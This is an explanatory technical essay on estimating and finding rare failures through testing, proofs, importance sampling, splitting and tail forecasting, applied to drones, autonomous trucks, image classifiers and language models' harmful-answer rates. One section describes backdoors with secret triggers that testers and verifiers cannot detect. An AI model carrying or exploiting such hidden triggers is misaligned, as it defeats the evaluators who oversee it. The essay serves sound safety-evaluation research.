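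This is the strongest case for small random samples, because several of these bugs were common. The hash function failed on every list, and the splitting function failed on almost any dictionary with more than one piece. These bugs went unnoticed because nobody had checked the right property. Once the agent did, a handful of random inputs was enough to find them. A hundred independent inputs have a 99.4% chance of revealing a bug that affects one input in 20, but only a 9.5% chance of revealing one that affects one input in 1,000.

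### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

Benchmarks for AI programmers usually run a model's code on a fixed set of tests. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that no finite set of tests can distinguish correct code from merely plausible code, much as Dijkstra argued about testing in general. One of their examples is Java's binary search, which finds the middle of a range by adding two positions and dividing by two. For nearly a decade, nobody noticed that in 32-bit arithmetic the sum can overflow when an array has more than a billion elements.

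Benchmark designers have repeatedly added better tests. When they extended the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that better tests help, but they expect the cycle to continue, especially if companies train models to pass the tests. They would instead require the model to prove that its code meets a formal specification.

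The experiment used two sets of small Lean tasks, Verina and VeriBench. Each model wrote a program. If the program passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, then up to 50 to prove it wrong. The table leaves out programs that failed before testing.

| Result | Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
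| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed, then proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed, then proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, but no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

The tests caught 131 wrong programs and the proofs caught none. Of the 382 programs that passed the tests, the model couldn't determine whether 316 were correct. Amrollahi and colleagues say this figure measures missing evidence, not how many wrong programs the tests missed. The undecided programs may well be correct.

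Their better evidence is six real bugs from SWE-Bench, which uses problems from open-source projects. In each case, a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from the repaired code, while the project's own tests do not. But they chose these cases to illustrate the argument, so the cases don't show how common such bugs are.

The success rate is low partly because the models were early ones, and later models have produced far longer proofs. Wrong specifications are a more lasting problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) checked CLEVER, another proof-based benchmark (unrelated to the robustness score of the same name), and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 tasks, all of which the benchmark's designers had accepted. A model can solve such a task by proving the wrong thing, or fail it despite writing sensible code. Proofs are still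 worth adding to benchmarks because they can expose errors that no one thought to test for, but I would keep the tests too.

### Which method finds more bugs for the same effort?

A bug with failure probability *p* takes about 1/*p* independent random tests to find, whereas the effort needed for a proof doesn't depend on *p*. If each test takes effort *c* and a proof takes effort *K*, random testing takes less effort whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*K*.

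The failure rate below which a proof is cheaper than testing can be very low. Suppose a computer runs 1,000 tests a second and costs five cents an hour. Then $1,000 pays for 72 billion tests, so a $1,000 proof is the cheaper way to find a particular bug only if the bug affects fewer than one input in 72 billion. But one proof attempt can expose every violation of its theorem, while rarer bugs take more tests to find. If as many bugs affect between one in a million and one in ten million inputs as affect between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, finding the rarer group takes a thousand times as many tests.

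Many bugs are also much harder or easier to reach than a single value of *p* suggests:

| Bug | Chance per random test | A cheap way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function gives every list the same code | Nearly 1, with the right property | A few random inputs |
| Four special bytes, checked one at a time | 1 in 4.29 billion | An adaptive fuzzer |
| Math.abs on the smallest integer | 1 in 4.29 billion | A solver, or trying every input |
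| Size calculation that overflows at 17 MB | 0 if inputs stop at 1 MB | A proof attempt |
| Messages readable with stolen keys | No failure for a crash oracle to see | A proof about secrecy |

Checking the results also takes effort. Maaz and colleagues had three experts review each high-priority bug, for an average of one hour per bug. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a bug report is still much easier for people to check than a proof's specification and machine model, where a single mistake may invalidate the whole claim.

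That disadvantage mostly disappears when the aim is to find bugs, because a failed proof can also lead to an ordinary bug report. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude translate a software toolkit into formal languages and got 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. Those fixes were useful even if the translation was incomplete. Tolmach and Klaus note that such a run doesn't show that the remaining code is correct, which would also require people to check that the model and the specification are right.

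## Can sampling be aimed at rare failures without losing its guarantee?

When failures are rare, almost every run in plain random testing passes. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states that estimating a probability near 10^−*r* with an error of about 10% takes 10^(*r*+2) runs. For a failure probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs, of which only about 100 fail. *Rare-event sampling* makes failures common in the tests, then corrects the estimate for this. It can need far fewer runs, but its error bar is reliable only if the tester directed the sampling towards every region where failures occur.

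### Importance sampling

Suppose the sideways wind follows a normal distribution *D* with an average of zero, and a drone crashes on landing if the wind from its left is more than 4.75 standard deviations above that average. About one landing in a million then ends in a crash. A tester with a simulator can instead draw winds from another distribution *Q*, with the same spread but an average at the crash threshold, so that about half the simulated landings crash.

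*Importance sampling* corrects for the change by giving each run a weight:

*p* = E*_D_*[fail(*x*)] = E*_Q_*[fail(*x*) × *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)],

where fail(*x*) is 1 if input *x* fails and 0 otherwise, and the subscript shows which distribution the inputs come from. The two averages are equal because multiplying the weight *D*/*Q* by the frequency *Q* gives back *D*. The only condition is that *Q* gives every failing input some chance of being drawn. Renderers weight their light paths in the same way.

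A wind right at the drone's limit is about 80,000 times more common under *Q* than in reality, so a crash there counts as 1/80,000 of a crash. Crashes in stronger winds count for less. The average weight of a crash is about two in a million, and half the simulated landings crash, so the estimated crash rate is one in a million. About 540 simulated landings are enough for a typical error of 10%.

The ideal *Q* would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they really occur. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single run would give the exact answer. But building that distribution requires already knowing *p*, as Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*.

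Weights become harder to control when a run has many random steps, because the run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If steering makes each of 200 steps just 5% more likely, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, faced this problem with walking and gripping robots. They trained a small network to predict which terrain or push would make the robot fail, and sampled those more often. They also gave every candidate a minimum probability so that no weight was infinite, but they warn that the weights can still be large.

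### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare failure in stages. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. For the drone, the score can simply be the wind from the left. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 winds from *D* and keep the strongest tenth, which are those above about 1.28 standard deviations.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy slightly at random, many times, rejecting changes that take it below 1.28 or that would make the winds depart from their natural proportions above that level.
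3. Keep the strongest tenth of these, and repeat.

The thresholds rise to about 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and finally 4.75. Each stage has a probability of about 1/10 given the one before, so the failure probability is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10^-6.

If the altered copies were independent, these 6,000 samples would give a typical error of 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match that. The tester doesn't have to know good thresholds in advance, because each one can be set where the top tenth of the samples begins. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains that with many samples, thresholds found this way give the same variance as the best fixed ones.

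Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, brought splitting to neural networks. They tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that a verifier had already proved or disproved. The network violated 172 of them. Splitting found a counterexample to each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion samples took about three minutes and missed the eight rarest violations.

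Copies of the same survivor start out identical, and it can take many changes to make them differ. Webb and colleagues changed each of 10,000 samples 1,000 times per stage, which takes about ten million runs of the network per stage. For a failure probability of 10^-6, splitting would take six stages and 60 million runs, about a third of what plain sampling needs for the same precision. At 10^-15, splitting would need 150 million runs and plain sampling about 7 × 10^16, so splitting saves far more when failures are extremely rare.

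If no failure exists, splitting never finishes, because the threshold keeps rising without reaching the failure point. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was about 10^-109 in one experiment, and report zero. However small that minimum is, the reliability of the result depends on the path the samples took.

### Rockets, racing cars and a verified controller

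Splitting discards a run that falls just short of the threshold. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard threshold with a penalty that grows smoothly with the distance from failure. The method increases the penalty in stages and uses the slope of the safety score to move samples towards failure. It compares samples from neighbouring stages to estimate how much rarer each stage is than the last. A neural network reshapes the space so that neighbouring stages overlap more, which makes the comparison more accurate. In theory, the computation needed for a given precision grows with (log *p*)² instead of 1/*p*, provided the samples have had time to spread out at each stage.

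They compared the methods with the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs. The errors below are root-mean-square errors over ten trials, as a fraction of the true probability.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple test function | 3.6 × 10^-6 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
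| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, first driver | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second driver | 9.5 × 10^-6 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

For the first rocket, plain sampling would need over four million runs to match neural bridge sampling. The racing figures are less certain. Even two million plain runs were not enough to establish the true probability, so the racing figures leave out any systematic error.

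Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car. The failures form a thin, twisted region, and altered copies had trouble moving around inside it. Other researchers had formally verified this car's controller for every starting position in a range, but only for a starting speed of zero. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, it failed about once in 62,500 starts, which doesn't contradict the proof.

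Industry practitioners reported using splitting to test self-driving systems, according to the review *From Research to Practice* (2026). They named the huge number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

### When the steering misses a region

Suppose the drone also crashes when the wind from its right exceeds 4.5 standard deviations. This happens on about 3.4 landings in a million, so the true failure probability is 4.4 in a million. A tester who knows only about wind from the left will use the same *Q* as before, centred on +4.75. The 540 landings will again give an estimate of one in a million, with an error bar of about 10%. More runs will shrink the error bar but leave the estimate at one in a million.

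The estimator is still unbiased, because *Q* gives winds from the right a probability of about one in 10^20. A crash in such a wind would have a weight of more than 100 trillion. The average is correct in the long run only because it includes these crashes, which are too rare to appear in any feasible number of samples.

Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this for two failure regions on either side of a normal distribution. With any realistic number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of only the region the tester knew about, and the measured error looks acceptable. They warn that no standard check detects this "under-estimation". *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem when the steered system is a language model.

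*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that splitting is also unbiased under fairly general conditions, but splitting can also miss a region. If the score doesn't indicate a dangerous region until a run is already inside it, the early stages discard the inputs closest to that region. All later samples descend from the surviving inputs, which may be far from it.

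A partial remedy is to draw some of the tests from *D* after all. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a project of Berkeley and the assurance company DNV, do this in three steps:

1. **Find.** A *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical approximation of the simulator, learns where the boundary between safe and unsafe seems to lie. It chooses new runs mostly near that boundary, where it is least sure of the outcome.
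2. **Target.** A share *s* of the tests comes from the region that the surrogate considers dangerous, and the rest from *D*. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − *s*), so a failure outside that region can't produce a gigantic weight.
3. **Certify.** A formula turns the weighted failures into an upper bound on *p* with a stated confidence. It uses the variance in the sample, so good steering makes the bound tighter.

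They tested this on a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights, with *s* = 0.15, a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error. The bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling, and the true value was about 1.37%. The surrogate had missed some of the failures, but the ordinary draws made up for this.

These failures were hardly rare, and the method would struggle with much rarer ones because its bound includes a term that steering cannot reduce. That term is 7 ln(2/α)/(3(1 − *s*)(*n* − 1)), where 1 − α is the confidence, and it is added to the estimate and a term for its variance. At 95% confidence and *s* = 0.15, it is about 10/*n*, so certifying a failure rate of one in a million would take at least ten million runs. By the rule of three, unsteered sampling would need three million if none of them failed.

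A better formula could lower the 10, but not by much. If the surrogate gives no weight to some region, only the ordinary draws can reach it, and they make up 85% of the tests. If that region has a probability of 3/(0.85*n*), or 3.5/*n*, there is a 5% chance that none of those draws lands in it. Any bound that allows for such a region must be at least that high. Steering can therefore measure known failures very precisely, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to rule out unknown ones.

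To do better, the tester has to know something about where failures can occur. Arief and colleagues assume that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success, so if one run is safe, all milder conditions are safe too. Their method counts all conditions not proven safe this way as possible failures, and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of that set. If the assumption holds, the set can't leave out a failure region, but it is an over-approximation, so the estimate may be much too high. For the drone, the assumption has to hold separately for wind from each side.

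According to DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, any such certificate also requires a simulator that resembles the real system well enough and a *D* that resembles real operation. Steering makes errors in *D* more serious, because the weights depend on how *D* behaves in its tails, where there is the least data. If real winds above 4.75 standard deviations are ten times more common than a normal distribution implies, the estimate will be ten times too low.

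### What a million images guarantee about the rest

A sample can also support a broader claim than a single failure rate without being aimed at failures. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) ask how robust an image classifier is on untested images. They draw random images and record how sure the network is of its answer for each one, κ, and the size of the smallest change they can find that alters the answer, ρ.

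Their theorem covers all combinations of κ and ρ at once. In one setting, it takes 989,534 images. With 99% confidence, the following then holds for every ρ, and for every κ that enough images reach:

- if none of the sampled images with a score of at least κ has a robustness below ρ,
- then fewer than 1% of all images with such a score have a robustness below ρ.

The number of images doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, because each image has become a point on a plane. The possible counterexamples for a given κ and ρ form a corner of that plane. A sample that hits every corner with a probability of at least ε is called an *ε-net*, and a random sample of size *n* is one, with a chance of error of at most δ, if

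*n* ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2*n*) − ln(1 − e^(−*n*ε/8))).

Here ε is 1 in 10,000, but the guarantee is 1% because it covers only images with a high enough score, which may be as few as 1% of all images. If the tester had fixed a single κ and ρ beforehand, the rule for clean tests would have required about 46,000 images. To be free to choose κ and ρ after seeing the results, the tester needs about 21 times as many.

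Despite the word "global", up to 1% of the confidently classified images may still be less robust than stated, and the theorem gives no way to tell which. The guarantee also depends on how the tester measures ρ. In the runs with nearly a million images, Blohm and colleagues used an attack algorithm, which can miss a smaller change that alters the classification. A verifier gives a proved lower limit on ρ for each image, but it is slower, so with one they used only 31,635 images and accepted a limit of 5% instead of 1%.

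The theorem is also sensitive to the distribution. If the distribution of real images differs from the sampled one by Λ (the largest difference in any event's probability between the two), the 1% becomes (0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ). A difference of only 0.001 raises it to 12%.

The guarantees held in most trials. Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding noise to existing images, and separate test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 trials. The researchers trace most of the 19 exceptions to a few unrepresentative sets of data. The other exceptions make up about 2.8% of the remaining trials, more than the 1% the theorem allows.

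### What an unsuccessful search shows

Many tools steer towards failures without any correction, because their users want examples to fix rather than a probability. Sinha and colleagues call this *falsification*. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two such tools on the motion-planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds errors to that vehicle's position as perceived by the truck.

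None of 2,000 simulations with random errors produced a collision, so by the rule of three, the collision rate under those errors is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence. One search tool trained an agent to choose errors that cause collisions, rewarding it for plausible ones. After 1,000 training runs, the agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further simulations. The other tool repeatedly trained a generator on the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision, and reached a collision rate of 3.1%.

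Neither percentage estimates a crash rate. The agent with the higher percentage had converged on a single, rather improbable pattern of errors. The generator found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and required much more plausible errors. Four of its nine collisions were physically unavoidable by the time the danger appeared, and the other five were the planner's fault. Engineers can now use these results to repair the planner, and the results are also consistent with the 2,000 clean runs.

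An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one. Its runs didn't come from *D*, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them, and the result depends heavily on how well the search was set up. Warner and colleagues tried the agent with four learning rates, which control how quickly it changes its behaviour. With two of the rates, it caused collisions in 96% of its training runs, and with the other two, in 3%. A team that tried only a poor setting on a slightly better truck might have found no collisions and concluded that the truck was safe.

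A search that finds no failures can be evidence that none exist, if the tester knows how often the search finds a failure when one exists. Suppose it finds nine out of ten failures of the relevant kind, and the tester thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of such a failure. After an unsuccessful search, that chance falls to about 9%. The tester has to estimate the detection rate, for example by planting known faults in similar systems, and the estimate will be too high if real faults are harder to find than planted ones. Readers can't make this calculation if they are told only that "extensive searching found no failures".

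Longer searches don't remove the difficulty. *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* (Downing and Bultan, 2023) suggests combining sampling, which is much faster where failures are common, with an analysis of the network's formulas, which can prove that there are no failures. Webb and colleagues recommend against using their own method when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the probability of the counterexamples under *D* may be below the method's cut-off, or even zero.

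### Failures with a secret trigger

The hardest failure for any search to find is one that someone has deliberately tied to a secret trigger. All the methods above need a hint, such as a score that rises or a slope that points towards the failure. A well-hidden trigger gives no hint, because an input that almost matches it behaves exactly like any other, so the tester can only guess. If the trigger amounts to 128 random bits, a trillion guesses have a chance of about 3 × 10^-27 of including it.

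A better search algorithm may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant failures in it, and no tester with a realistic amount of computing power can find an input where the altered model differs from an honest one. For some kinds of model, this remains true even if the tester can read all the weights.

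A statistical bound on such a model can be correct for ordinary users, who will almost never enter the trigger by chance, but it gives no protection against someone who knows the secret. Verification has the same limit where the theorem covers testers who can read the weights. A sound verifier would never certify the altered model as free of such failures. If it could quickly certify the unaltered one, it would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier would therefore have to return "unknown" for nearly all unaltered models too.

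## What can be established about rare failures of language models?

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the chosen token added to the text. Even for a single prompt, there are too many possible answers to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^640 different answers of 128 tokens, or about one paragraph.

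The bounds that verifiers calculate for image classifiers don't carry over to language models either. They tend to loosen with every layer, and large language models have billions of parameters, compared with at most 138 million in the verification competition. The smallest change to a prompt replaces a whole token, so prompts have no equivalent of a tiny change in brightness. Nobody has a formula for "harmful" either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) adds that existing verification methods can't readily handle the random choice of each token, which then becomes part of the next input.

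The worst-case claim, that no answer a model can give is harmful, is usually false. The standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can produce any text, including any harmful text. The claim can be true only if the software discards unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the ten most likely at each step. Otherwise, it is more useful to ask how likely a harmful answer is.

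### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because the prompts that can cause it rarely do. As before, *q* is the chance that a given prompt causes the failure on one try, and *p* is the average of *q* over all prompts.

A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness of the answers. At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely token each time, so a prompt always gets the same answer. At temperature 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

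Testers who try each prompt once can miss most of the prompts that sometimes fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests, first once at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on the single try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
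|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Estimating how rare a prompt is

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature to 0 so that only the prompt was random. They asked how often a random prompt makes a model output a chosen token next. They tested three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and drew prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, in which each token is independent of the others.

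Running 4.3 billion prompts for each model and distribution gave estimates of the true token probabilities. The tokens chosen for the test had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The rarest appeared only about four times, so their estimates are rough. Each estimation method then got about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

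Two of the methods use importance sampling, favouring prompts that raise the chosen token's score. One adjusts each position in the prompt separately, while the other changes one token at a time in a complete prompt, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

The other two methods don't need to find a prompt that produces the token. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The more ambitious one, *quadratic logit decomposition*, works as follows:

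1. Run the model on *n* random prompts and record the 512 numbers from which it calculates its final scores.
2. Split each list of numbers into two parts that add up to it.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, and count how many of the *n*² combinations would produce the token.

Suppose the token appears only when both parts of a prompt are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 prompts. Among 65,000 prompts, about 6.5 will have an unusual first part and about 6.5 an unusual second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 have two unusual parts, so the estimated probability is one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent.

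The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared errors into the factor by which an estimate was typically too high or too low:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, complete prompts | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

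Even these figures overstate how well the methods would work on an unknown failure, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A tester investigating an unknown failure couldn't do that. None of the methods has a guaranteed limit on its error. With more runs, quadratic logit decomposition improved for a while but stayed worse than importance sampling, because the two parts aren't independent.

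Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human interests. Their paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, explains why ARC remains more interested in methods that don't search for failures. Its example is a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, so importance sampling would report zero. But treating the hash as random immediately gives a probability of about one in 2^256.

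### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

A developer may be able to test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how high *q* will be for the worst prompt in the larger set. They measure *q* for each test prompt, take the ten highest values and fit the curve

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *cn*^(−*k*),

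where *Q*(*n*) is the value of *q* that one prompt in *n* exceeds. For example, if *Q* is one in a million at 100 prompts and one in 1,000 at 1,000 prompts, the exponent has halved from −6 to −3. The curve then halves it again for each further factor of ten, which gives 3% at 10,000 prompts and 18% at 100,000.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, as CLEVER's does. It assumes that a transformed version of *q* belongs to the Gumbel family, another of the three families in the theorem. Anthropic, where most of the team worked, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting the temperature further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, and the method's predictions could miss a similar change in *q*.

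Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the exact probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer. This calculation takes a single run, so it needs less computation than sampling, but it leaves out every other harmful answer.

They used up to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

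A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured *q* by sampling answers and checking them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

This is good evidence that the trend often continues for another factor of ten or a hundred. It doesn't guarantee any particular forecast, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model. Even if no attacker adapts, the method also fails for a prompt with a secret trigger, because the ten worst ordinary prompts carry no information about it. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports statistical limitations in the standard ways of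 predicting how a model will perform over many attempts, which is a related problem.

### Estimating rare answers to one prompt

Angell and colleagues estimated *q* for individual prompts by importance sampling, using answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. The importance weights can vary enormously for long answers, as in any run with many random steps. The researchers reduced this variation by mixing the copy's probabilities with the original's and by letting the original finish answers that the copy had started.

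With 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt, the estimates broadly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. That supports the method for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. For rarer failures, 10,000 ordinary answers usually contain none, and the comparison excluded prompts where this happened. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far below what this check could confirm. They could also be much too low if the original model has a way of failing that the copy rarely shows.

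That estimate, for Phi-4, also shows that *q* for one prompt can be a poor guide to *q* for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One rewording of this request had an estimated *q* of 0.15%, which is 300 million times higher. If a user picked one of the 26 versions at random, *q* would average at least 0.006%, and nearly all of that could come from a single wording. An average over prompts can therefore depend mostly on rare prompts with a high *q*.

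They then randomly divided about 7,700 rewordings into two groups and used the *q* values in one to predict the worst case in the other. The prediction was accurate, but the test was probably easy. Unless they kept all rewordings of a request in the same group, nearly every request would have had rewordings in both. Predicting the worst case among entirely new requests would be a harder test.

In the 2026 forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate failure rates instead of reweighting. They blend the scores of a model with those of a less safe version of it. Setting α = 0 gives the less safe version, and α = 1 gives the original. They found that once the failure rate is well below 100%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If a blend fails on 10% of tries at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1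 gives a failure rate of about 0.03% for the original model.

When failure counts are small, chance can shift such a line considerably. With 100 tries at α = 0.7, a tester expects one failure but has a 26% chance of seeing two or more. Seeing two would raise the estimate at α = 1 from 0.03% to 0.18%. Pernice and Aranguri fit more than two points, which makes the line steadier, but they acknowledge that they observed the straight-line relationship empirically and that it may not hold elsewhere.

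The factor of 30 in their title refers to how well the method sorts prompts. They took harmful requests on which the small model Qwen 3 4B had not failed in 100 tries, and divided them by whether it failed at least once in 100,000 tries. They scored each method by the chance that it gave a prompt from the failing group a higher estimate than one from the other group. Plain sampling needed up to 30 times as many runs to score as well. A method could sort the prompts perfectly and still make every estimate ten times too low, so this result gives no error margin for *q*.

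*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives error bars as well as estimates. The researchers looked for unusually hard-to-read stories from a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. Their method cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. A further calculation combines runs that favoured difficult text to different degrees and corrects for that bias.

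With the same budget of about 400 million tokens, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude below those in the plain sample. But the error bars are reliable only if the runs explored enough different stories. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some of the estimates for the rarest outcomes changed by nearly their full value. They consider those estimates right to within an order of magnitude. They also warn that the method needs a score that rises smoothly towards the failure, which many safety problems don't have.

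### A lower bound that can't be too high

All these estimates could be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on *q* that is guaranteed to hold if the oracle is right. They use the exact probability that a language model computes for every possible next token.

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each step adds one token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Nazeri and colleagues count every continuation of a harmful partial answer as a failure, so those continuations need not be explored.

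Suppose a model starts its answer with "No" 98% of the time and "Well" 2% of the time. After "Well", one token with a probability of 1% makes the answer harmful. After "No", the only harmful token found so far has a probability of one in 100,000. The two failing branches have probabilities of

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 and 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.0000098.

They don't overlap, so *q* is at least 0.00021. Unexplored branches may contain more failures, but these can only add to the total.

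The search has to choose which branches to explore:

1. Score every unfinished branch, based on its probability and on how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers.
2. Extend the branch with the highest score by each of the *K* likeliest next tokens.
3. Give each new partial answer to the oracle. If it fails, add its probability to the bound and stop extending that branch.
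4. After half the computing budget is gone, use the rest to follow promising branches further, always adding the likeliest token.

A bad score wastes time and leaves the bound low, but it can't make the bound wrong. More computing can only raise it.

The Clopper-Pearson lower limit stays at zero until the tester sees a failure, which would take about 4,800 answers on average if the failure rate *q* were 0.00021. One failure in *n* answers then raises the lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval to about 0.025/*n*. The limit may fall again after more answers without failures, and it is higher than *q* in up to 2.5% of campaigns.

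Nazeri and colleagues compared the methods with a budget of 1,000 tokens each. These results are for temperature 1, with only the ten likeliest tokens allowed at each step:

| Model and type of request | Share of sampled answers that failed | Clopper-Pearson range | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 | 0 to 26% | 2.3 × 10^-14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10^-7 |
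| Llama 3.2 3B, robbery | 0 | 0 to 10.2% | 1.8 × 10^-8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, robbery | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4.2 × 10^-9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hacking | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5.2 × 10^-16 |

In the first three rows, the tree proves that failures are possible even though sampling found none. For Llama 3.2 3B and explosives, a tester might need over two million sampled answers to see one failure. The Phi-4 bound has less practical importance by itself. If the true failure rate were as low as the bound and users sent the request a billion times a day, the model would fail about once every 120 years.

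A lower bound proves that there is some risk, but it can't prove that a model is safe, because the true rate could be much higher. In the last row, the tree gives a lower bound of five in 10^16, while a handful of sampled answers show that the failure rate is probably above one in 200. Using the tree's figure as an estimate would probably understate the rate by a factor of at least ten trillion.

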